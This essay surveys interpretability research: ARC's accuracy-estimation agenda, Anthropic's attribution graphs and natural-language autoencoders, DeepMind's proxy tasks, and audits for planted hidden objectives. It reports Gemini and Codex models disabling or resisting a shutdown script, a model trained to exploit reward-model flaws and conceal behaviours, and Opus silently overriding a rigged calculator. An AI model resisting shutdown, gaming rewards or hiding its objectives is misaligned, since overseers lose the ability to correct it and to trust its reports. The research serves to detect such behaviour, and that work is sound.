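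For the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were about as efficient as random sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but it learned enough to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for the trained network.

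### The network with 432 parameters

The next network has sixteen neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC looked for features in it and found a group of neurons that keep track of the largest number so far. The table gives the approximate activations of five of them, using ARC's numbering, after the network has read 3, 8 and 5.

| Neuron | What it computes, approximately | Activation |
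|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 8 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number before the latest | 0 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two before the latest | 3 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. Here neuron 6 has a lower activation than neuron 7, so 8, the number before the latest, is the largest so far. The largest of the remaining numbers is then the second-largest overall.

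ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. The features it had found were clear, but by its own test ARC had not explained the trained network. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not say what they do. It also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the 22 in the handmade network. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, just as the clock algorithm is one way to add, but the trained network may do it differently.

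The descriptions in the table are also approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complicated neurons. To estimate accuracy, a researcher has to know how often those errors add up to a wrong answer. ARC could not work this out, so it had no estimate that could compete with running the network. It challenged other researchers to find an estimate for this network that matches random sampling, and said that success would be a major breakthrough. It expects full understanding by surprise accounting to be harder still.

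### Progress since January 2026

Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in four neurons. The figure was closer to 95 per cent for some groups of inputs. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

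The other reader found that the network becomes 100 per cent accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero, so the smaller numbers cause its mistakes by interfering. This reader also found that the activations follow a spiral as the network processes the list, and that the network converts the angle into a position. When asked to use these findings to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, the reader gave formulas for how the network handles each pair of positions but did not give an estimate.

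ARC has published several posts on related work since then without announcing a solution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes its main advance, a method for untrained networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs. It then calculates the averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

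For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than random sampling with the same amount of computation. They were especially good at rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Random sampling with 5,695 runs would almost certainly produce no such event.

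The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and with eight middle layers its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method also has good guarantees only for random weights, which contain no learned algorithm to explain. Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks will need access to the history of training to separate what the network learned from what is still random.

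ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to improve on these methods, again for random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the ultimate goal is to do the same for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard". AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the deadline for estimates on networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units.

Winer writes that ARC's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's learned structure into a better estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious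 goals in time at about 10 per cent.

### Whether predicting accuracy amounts to understanding

Someone can know exactly how accurate a network is without knowing why, so the accuracy figure alone cannot be ARC's goal. Beating random sampling is not enough either. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry in ARC's contest, reported a score 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference. The entry used a faster way of multiplying matrices and the same evenly spaced inputs for every network, a choice of inputs that tells us nothing about how a particular network works.

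So the test depends mostly on the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic, which ARC cannot define. The lack of a definition hardly matters in clear cases, since nobody would mistake testing a network on a set of inputs for a deduction from its weights. It could matter a great deal for a complicated method that combines deduction with observation.

An accuracy figure is also an average. Two networks can both be right 95 per cent of the time and fail on different inputs, and an estimate can be right because two errors in the explanation cancel out. ARC's practice of adding noise to the weights helps. A method that still gives the right accuracy after thousands of random changes to the network has in effect been tested on thousands of what-if questions, which is close to how Grimm tests whether someone understands why the coffee spilled. But these questions are all about accuracy, and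 the teams studying shuffles disagreed about how the network gets from its inputs to its answer.

We learn more about the two-neuron network from the steps of the deduction than from its result. A researcher could find the result, about one mistake in 13,000, by running the network a million times. Only the deduction shows that the mistakes happen when the numbers are within about 1 part in 2,048 of each other, and why.

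The test is therefore better at showing that an explanation is incomplete than at showing that someone understands the network. ARC's five neurons had clear roles, and an ablation would probably have confirmed that they matter, but trying to calculate the accuracy showed how much was missing from the explanation.

### Whether a person has to understand the explanation

The two-neuron explanation fits on a page, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to stay that short. It says the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A computer program would read it and produce the estimates. *AlgZoo* describes this approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

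If grasping is an ability, as many philosophers think, then the program and the explanation together would have much of that ability, but the people using them would not. Like Pritchard's boy, these people would be relying on a source. Their source would be better than his, because they could understand the general method and check its estimates on smaller networks, but they still could not explain the network's behaviour themselves.

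That would be enough for some purposes. A company deciding whether to release a model may need only a trustworthy estimate of how often the model will do something terrible. Winer describes a plan in which developers would keep training a model against such an estimate until it was acceptably low, without anyone having to read the explanation.

The drawback is that a program computes only what someone has told it to compute. If someone had used it to calculate the pneumonia network's accuracy on past records, the figure would have been high and given nobody a reason to ask about asthma. Objectual understanding includes knowing which further questions to ask, and under ARC's plan people would still have to work those out without being able to read the explanation.

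### Inputs that the estimate does not cover

ARC's accuracy figures for these networks assume that the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. If the two-neuron network instead receives pairs of numbers that differ by only 1 part in 10,000, the mismatch between a₀ and a₁ is larger than the difference between the numbers. For positive pairs, the network then always picks the same position, so it is right only about half the time if the order is random. The original estimate of 1 mistake in 13,000 doesn't apply to these inputs, but anyone with the explanation can calculate a new one without running the network.

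Christiano hopes to do this for large models. He argues that if researchers knew why a model gives accurate answers in training, they could predict when it would stop doing so. For example, it might answer truthfully only when it detects signs of training. Nobody can yet do anything similar for a language model. He notes that the only way to learn how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6 will solve is to run it.

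It is harder to see how this would work for parts of a network that do nothing during training. Suppose a network contains a few neurons that become active only when one of the inputs is above a million. They don't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an explanation that ignores them can still estimate that accuracy perfectly. Surprise accounting would not require the explanation to mention them either, because it covers only why the network does well on the inputs it was trained for. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this problem for a model that secretly plans to misbehave. The explanation would have to cover the plan without having to cover everything else that contributes nothing to the model's performance. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

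There is also no formula for the inputs that people give to a chatbot. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often its users will ask for help with homework. Winer would learn about the inputs from samples and use deduction only for the model. His reason is that nobody has optimised the users to fool the researchers. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

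## Explaining single behaviours in Claude

To pass ARC's test, researchers must account for a network's performance across all its inputs. Researchers at Anthropic have tried the narrower task of explaining one output at a time, in a far larger network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines, for example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds two numbers and finds a rhyme.

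### A more readable copy

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a *replacement model*, a copy of the network in which more readable features replace the MLPs. These features are like those of a sparse autoencoder, except that they calculate an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

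The copy is rough. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of a smaller, 18-layer model, leaving out the easiest predictions, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. They therefore correct the copy before studying a particular prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add an *error term* equal to the difference. They also record how the original's attention moved information between tokens on that prompt, and make the copy do the same. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would compensate however bad the features were.

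Once the attention is fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if the total is high enough. The researchers draw these influences as arrows in an *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the next token. The graph also includes the error terms, which have arrows leading out but none leading in, because nobody knows what produced them. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

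The graph describes the copy, which may reach the same output as Haiku in a different way. The last step is therefore to intervene on Haiku itself, by suppressing a group of features and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, but some of the checks could not have failed. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer must match the graph. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in what Haiku writes.

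### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In its simplified graph for this prompt, some paths estimate the size of the answer while others, running in parallel, work out its last digit.

| Step | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the two numbers | near 36, near 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Features of the pair | near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
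| Features of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues could label these features unusually well because they ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Earlier, they had relied on examples of ordinary text and made mistakes, such as taking the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They point out that such mistakes must be much more common with features for concepts such as refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

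The middle row of the table may seem roundabout, but a network of this kind cannot go straight from the numbers to their sum. Suppose a feature became active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, because both make 5. Let u be what it receives from the first number and v what it receives from the second. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are high enough to activate the feature, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The network therefore needs features for particular pairs, which work like a memorised addition table.

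The interventions mostly supported this. Suppressing the features for a last digit weakened the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact, and suppressing the features for size did the reverse. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit is right, and the 8 would come from adding the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers could predict which digit would change but not always its new value.

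Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it doesn't match the graph, in which the tens come from a rough estimate. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that Haiku learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations people had written, and few people add by estimating the size and looking up the last digit. Haiku's explanation was clear and plausible but false, and someone who believed it would have had no reason to look further.

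The traced explanation also applies beyond written sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active in astronomical tables and academic citations too. In one citation, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36. It correctly gave 1995, but gave 1998 when the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9. They don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

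Another team might divide the same computation differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found evidence for something like the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think their features amount to coarser and finer versions of that method, and accept that their description may not be the simplest.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues can explain why Haiku answered 95 and say roughly what it would have answered with some of its features suppressed. This is a coarse kind of explanatory understanding. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even in these they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

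The features also left out much of the computation, even before anyone simplified the graphs. The average error in reproducing Haiku's MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through features, and the other 39 per cent came from error terms. The copy also became less reliable over longer chains of steps. Changing its activations had similar effects one layer later to making the same change in the original model, but the differences grew quickly after that.

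The method's gaps are systematic. The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so they learn little about any answer that depends on those patterns. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this to a feature that marks B as the option to choose, but doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. At the scrambled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

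The graphs also make it hard to explain behaviours that depend on inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name switches them off. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer means explaining why those features were inactive, but the graphs leave out inactive features unless a researcher already suspects a particular one.

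In 2025 the method worked best on short, ordinary prompts where the model's answer did not depend mainly on attention, and it explained one token at a time. These limits make it a poor way to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found nothing wrong, suspicion of a model should fall only very modestly, because the methods might well have missed the problem.

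### Activations described in words

Even when tracing works, a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool whose results anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn a set of activations, h, into a few paragraphs of English. They train the other, which sees only the English, to turn it back into activations, ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the description:

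score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − mean|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description did no better than always guessing the average activations. The finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. Early versions sometimes produced gibberish that the second copy could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of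 the words.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before Haiku had written any of the next, which ended in "rabbit". In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions of its activations at the same point repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as they intended about half the time. The description had evidently captured something that affects the rhyme, although the failures suggest that it captured only part of the plan.

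The same description quoted a line about someone "wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such inventions are common. When the researchers checked descriptions against the text the model had read, claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the copy writing the descriptions could draw its own inferences and describe structure that is "not actually present" in the activations. The copy is a language model, and language models can give fluent but wrong explanations, as Haiku did when it described how it did addition.

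A true description covers what the activations contain at one point, but not how the model computed it, so descriptions work best together with attribution graphs. In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the suggestion that the model had worked out the answer first. Features for numbers ending in 91 had been active while it read the question, and they outweighed the feature for 92 that came from the calculator.

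Descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers, a discovery that did not require the descriptions to be accurate in every detail.

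Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of how well the tool uncovers a hidden motive. An AI agent investigated a version of Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 per cent without it. The researchers had first changed the rules for grading the agent to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but probably helped the tool.

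This is a real improvement, but it would not reassure anyone much about a model that passed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an investigation would find it 15 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 8.6 per cent

Repeated investigations would lower it further only if they did not all miss the motive for the same reason.

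Barez and colleagues reviewed research of both kinds and still described a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow.

### Why safety may require more than separate explanations

Even if Anthropic traced thousands of prompts as successfully as it traced 36 + 59, it might still not know how Claude works as a whole. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of individual outputs do not provide this knowledge, however many are collected, and that safety depends on it. Developers cannot test every input, so they need to know how a system's parts work together to predict how it will handle inputs unlike any they have tried.

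One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would highlight the label, but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other pictures.

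Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the working parts and how they are organised. Their example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves by detecting short edges and then combining them into lines. The team set the weights of a second network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook argue that this approach can work for language models despite their size, because patterns recur throughout a network and an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter.

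Their examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The researchers who studied CLIP could predict a whole class of mistakes from one fact about some of its neurons, and a circuit for curves is a small part of InceptionV1. In both cases, an explanation that covered many inputs was enough. The stronger conclusion is more convincing when nobody knows where the danger lies. A developer worried about written labels knows which neurons to study, but an unknown fault could be in any part of the network that nobody has explained.

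Circuit tracing is the sort of research Kästner and Crook want, but each graph covers only one prompt, which is the limitation they complain about. Some graphs are connected, because the same feature handles 6 plus 9 in a sum and in a citation, so explaining one partly explains the other. But the connection is often hard to see. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. The replacement model had apparently split one job among many narrower features, and larger replacement models split jobs even more finely.

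Tracing more prompts in the same way would not fill the gaps either. If the method fails on three prompts in four, mostly where attention is decisive or the text is unusual, a thousand more graphs would leave the same kinds of behaviour unexplained. Attempts to make a model misbehave often use unusual text.

### Whether an approximate copy is enough

Researchers could perhaps reach objectual understanding sooner if their account of the network did not have to be entirely true. Páez defends this possibility in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He compares a simplified model of a network to a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnel positions but helps passengers understand the system because it shows the lines, stations and connections correctly. Scientists also use idealised models that are literally false. Páez concludes that the best available way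 to reach objectual understanding of a network is through a simpler model that approximates it. He also thinks that understanding a single decision is a local form of objectual understanding, because nobody can say what the network would have done in other circumstances without knowing something about how it works.

Páez also settles for approximation because he thinks a true causal explanation of a neural network's decisions is impossible in principle, given the role of chance in training and the millions of interdependent values inside a network. That claim is too strong. Chance in training affects which weights a network ends up with, but researchers can still read those weights and intervene on the activations. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed Haiku's answer, which is a true causal fact about Haiku. Páez's case for approximate models doesn't need the stronger claim, since a true explanation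 could be possible but too long for anyone to use.

He sets three conditions for a good approximate model. It must fit the original well enough, its users must know where it stops being reliable, and they must be able to understand it. The replacement model for Haiku was built with much the same aims, and it meets some of these conditions better than others.

Whether the copy is good enough depends on the purpose. It can reveal a lot about which features matter to a short answer. In tests, its estimates of how strongly one feature influences another agreed fairly well with the effects of ablation (a rank correlation of 0.72). But it can't reliably predict the effects a change will have many layers later. The corrected copy, which reproduces Haiku's output exactly, works only for the prompt it was corrected for.

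On the second condition, the error terms are a strength because they show researchers how much is missing from each graph. But they only record where the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, so they miss cases where the features reproduce it in a different way from Haiku. Attention adds no error either, because the researchers copy it from the original model. A graph could therefore have small error terms and still leave out the most important step, as the graph for the question about the war may have done. Páez warns that approximate models can give false assurance.

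The third condition depends on who the users are. A graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, even after the program has removed most of it. Anthropic's researchers can work with a graph that size, and they draw simpler diagrams for everyone else. A doctor or a regulator would see only the diagram, which is easier to understand because it leaves out even more.

A larger difficulty is that an attribution graph covers a single prompt, whereas a subway map covers the whole network. The closest equivalent to such a map for Haiku would be the full set of weights between its 30 million replacement features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret these weights and largely succeeded for two-digit addition, because they could restrict the map to features that are active on sums. Most of the connections made sense, and they showed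 how features for pairs of digits feed into features for sums in general, beyond the one sum the researchers had traced. By Páez's standard, this is a good candidate for objectual understanding of how Haiku adds.

Outside such narrow subjects, the researchers found most of the connections hard to interpret. Some connections have large weights but no effect on what the model does, because the two features are never active together. The researchers can filter these out by keeping only pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature always switches another off, that pair is never active together either, so the filter also removes connections like the one that stops Haiku from saying it doesn't know when it sees a familiar name.

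## Google DeepMind's decision to stop seeking complete explanations

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, and judge its methods by how much they helped with those problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks whether it is just giving up and answers "Maybe?" It did abandon its old goal without reaching it. But it had wanted complete explanations mainly because they might make advanced AI safe, and it no longer thinks safety requires them.

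### Proxy tasks

The team is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It can't test its methods on systems that don't exist yet, so it chooses an intermediate goal, which it calls a *North Star*. It then looks for a *proxy task* that lets researchers measure progress toward that goal on today's models. For example, the North Star might be to stop models from acting differently in tests. Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a proxy task for that goal.

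A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. It can still mislead them if they focus on the score. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a set of such cases and miss every model that lied without saying so.

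Some proxy tasks test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she can explain why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, then make the change and check whether it works. The team accepts any such prediction, as long as it is about the model's behavior and not only about features or circuits.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without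 examining the model's activations.

That was reasonable for Gemini, since the DeepMind team had a hypothesis and had tested it. But Palisade, a group that studies the same behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' activations.

### What sparse autoencoders left out

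The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how closely the reconstructed activations matched the originals for a given number of features. The match improved but stayed well short of perfect, and the team could not say how close it had to be for the features to be useful. The errors also seemed to contain more than noise, since larger autoencoders found new concepts in the errors of smaller ones.

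In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a practical test in which they tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included *jailbreaks*, text meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

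Smith and colleagues expected a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features to have an advantage over one that uses every activation, because it has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as the number of exclamation marks.

The results were the opposite. An ordinary probe that used all the activations was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit its training prompts. One that used about 20 features could fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

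A probe trained on the rewritten activations also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the originals. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful requests in Gemma's activations, so an explanation built only from its features would omit that information too. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma had no single concept of it.

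The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. Features may be more useful for noticing things nobody was looking for. They helped Smith and colleagues discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed those differences before the main comparison. This advantage may be small. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods were about as good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. The DeepMind team cut back its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploration.

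### Why the team settled for partial understanding

Disappointment with one method would not by itself justify giving up on complete explanations, but the team also points to self-repair, or the hydra effect. Because of this effect, a researcher who ablates a component and sees no change can't conclude that the component did nothing. Modern models are also harder to study because they write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly by chance and use outside tools, so a single answer may depend on thousands of steps.

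The team thought partial understanding had already been useful. Researchers had found that models plan ahead and represent whether they recognise a name. They had also steered Sonnet 4.5 without knowing much about how it recognised tests, although it remains unclear what that experiment showed about the model.

The team pictures a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. Researchers have succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb. ARC's 432-parameter network fits this picture.

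The team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to look for limits on how much it can matter. Ignoring it is sensible when the goal is to learn what mainly drives a common behaviour, but much riskier when the goal is to rule out a rare one, because a rule that hardly ever affects the output could still cause a disaster.

The team called reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not claim that ambitious work was useless or should stop. It said it could not rule out that the bet would pay off with more time, and reported that its own members disagreed about how much basic science to do. It advised the next researcher choosing what to work on to pick a proxy task, which it thought would probably do more good. It also wanted teams attempting complete reverse engineering to show, like everyone else, that their methods help with real tasks, and not only that their approximation errors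 are shrinking.

### Finding an objective that someone has planted

One proxy task comes close to testing what interpretability is for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a Claude model a hidden objective and invited teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that scores their answers. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues invented a list of such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They trained the Claude model on fictional documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned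 a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams looked for the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The teams that succeeded had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the team that failed had neither, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference. The DeepMind team admired the study but suspected that the training data had mattered a great deal. A small fraction of the documents in it were obviously suspicious, and some of the solutions were in effect elaborate ways of searching for them. Anthropic's later experiment with activations described in English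 supports this suspicion, since an AI agent without the training data seldom identified a similar motive, though the agent may also have been a worse investigator than a team of people.

Nobody writes documents about an objective that a model acquires by accident. If training on a reward model's scores led a model to pursue high scores as a goal, the evidence would be spread across millions of ordinary training examples, and a search for suspicious text might find nothing. The objective might also be less tidy than a planted one. If it were a collection of habits that no short description fits, two investigators could reasonably disagree about whether they had found it.

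When researchers plant an objective in a model, the investigators can also find out afterward whether they are right. In a real audit, nobody can tell the team whether it has missed an objective, even if it has already found one.

The experiment is still valuable, because planting an objective is the only way to measure how often investigators miss one. Measuring this well would take many more attempts. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

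### Audits of 56 models

In a later attempt, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in different versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some versions flattered users, some opposed AI regulation, and some were secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers then trained all 56 versions not to admit what they were doing.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

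| What the agent could do besides talk to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have a second AI write many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Have a second AI set up conversations in which the model wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Have a second AI write the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders helped very little with any kind of model, and steering towards honesty made the agent worse. Some tools that read or change activations did help with the easier models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour using documents and discouraged confessions with the weaker of two methods, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.

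Models were much easier to investigate when the researchers had planted a behaviour by training them on documents describing it than when they had used example conversations showing it. Behaviour that arises by accident is probably more like the second kind, because ordinary training rewards what a model does and seldom includes a description of its faults. If so, the original audit used one of the easier cases.

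Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the useful results from the noise, or had the right evidence but did not work out what it meant. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools. Barez and colleagues report a similar finding from another group, whose agents gained no clear benefit from a tool that describes activations in words.

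These results support DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods, and they cast doubt on the assumption that access to a model's activations would be decisive. But an investigator who relies on conversation can find only the behaviours she manages to provoke. Every tool in the table would probably miss a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

### Gao's case for knowing why a method works

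Leo Gao, who studies interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not his employer. He compares working without understanding to fixing a program by changing settings until it runs. The program may work for now, but whoever fixed it doesn't know what would break it again. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to see that it is about to fail.

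The British navy had this problem when it replaced lemons with limes, and Anthropic had it when its steering vectors did not change how often Opus 4.5 misbehaved.

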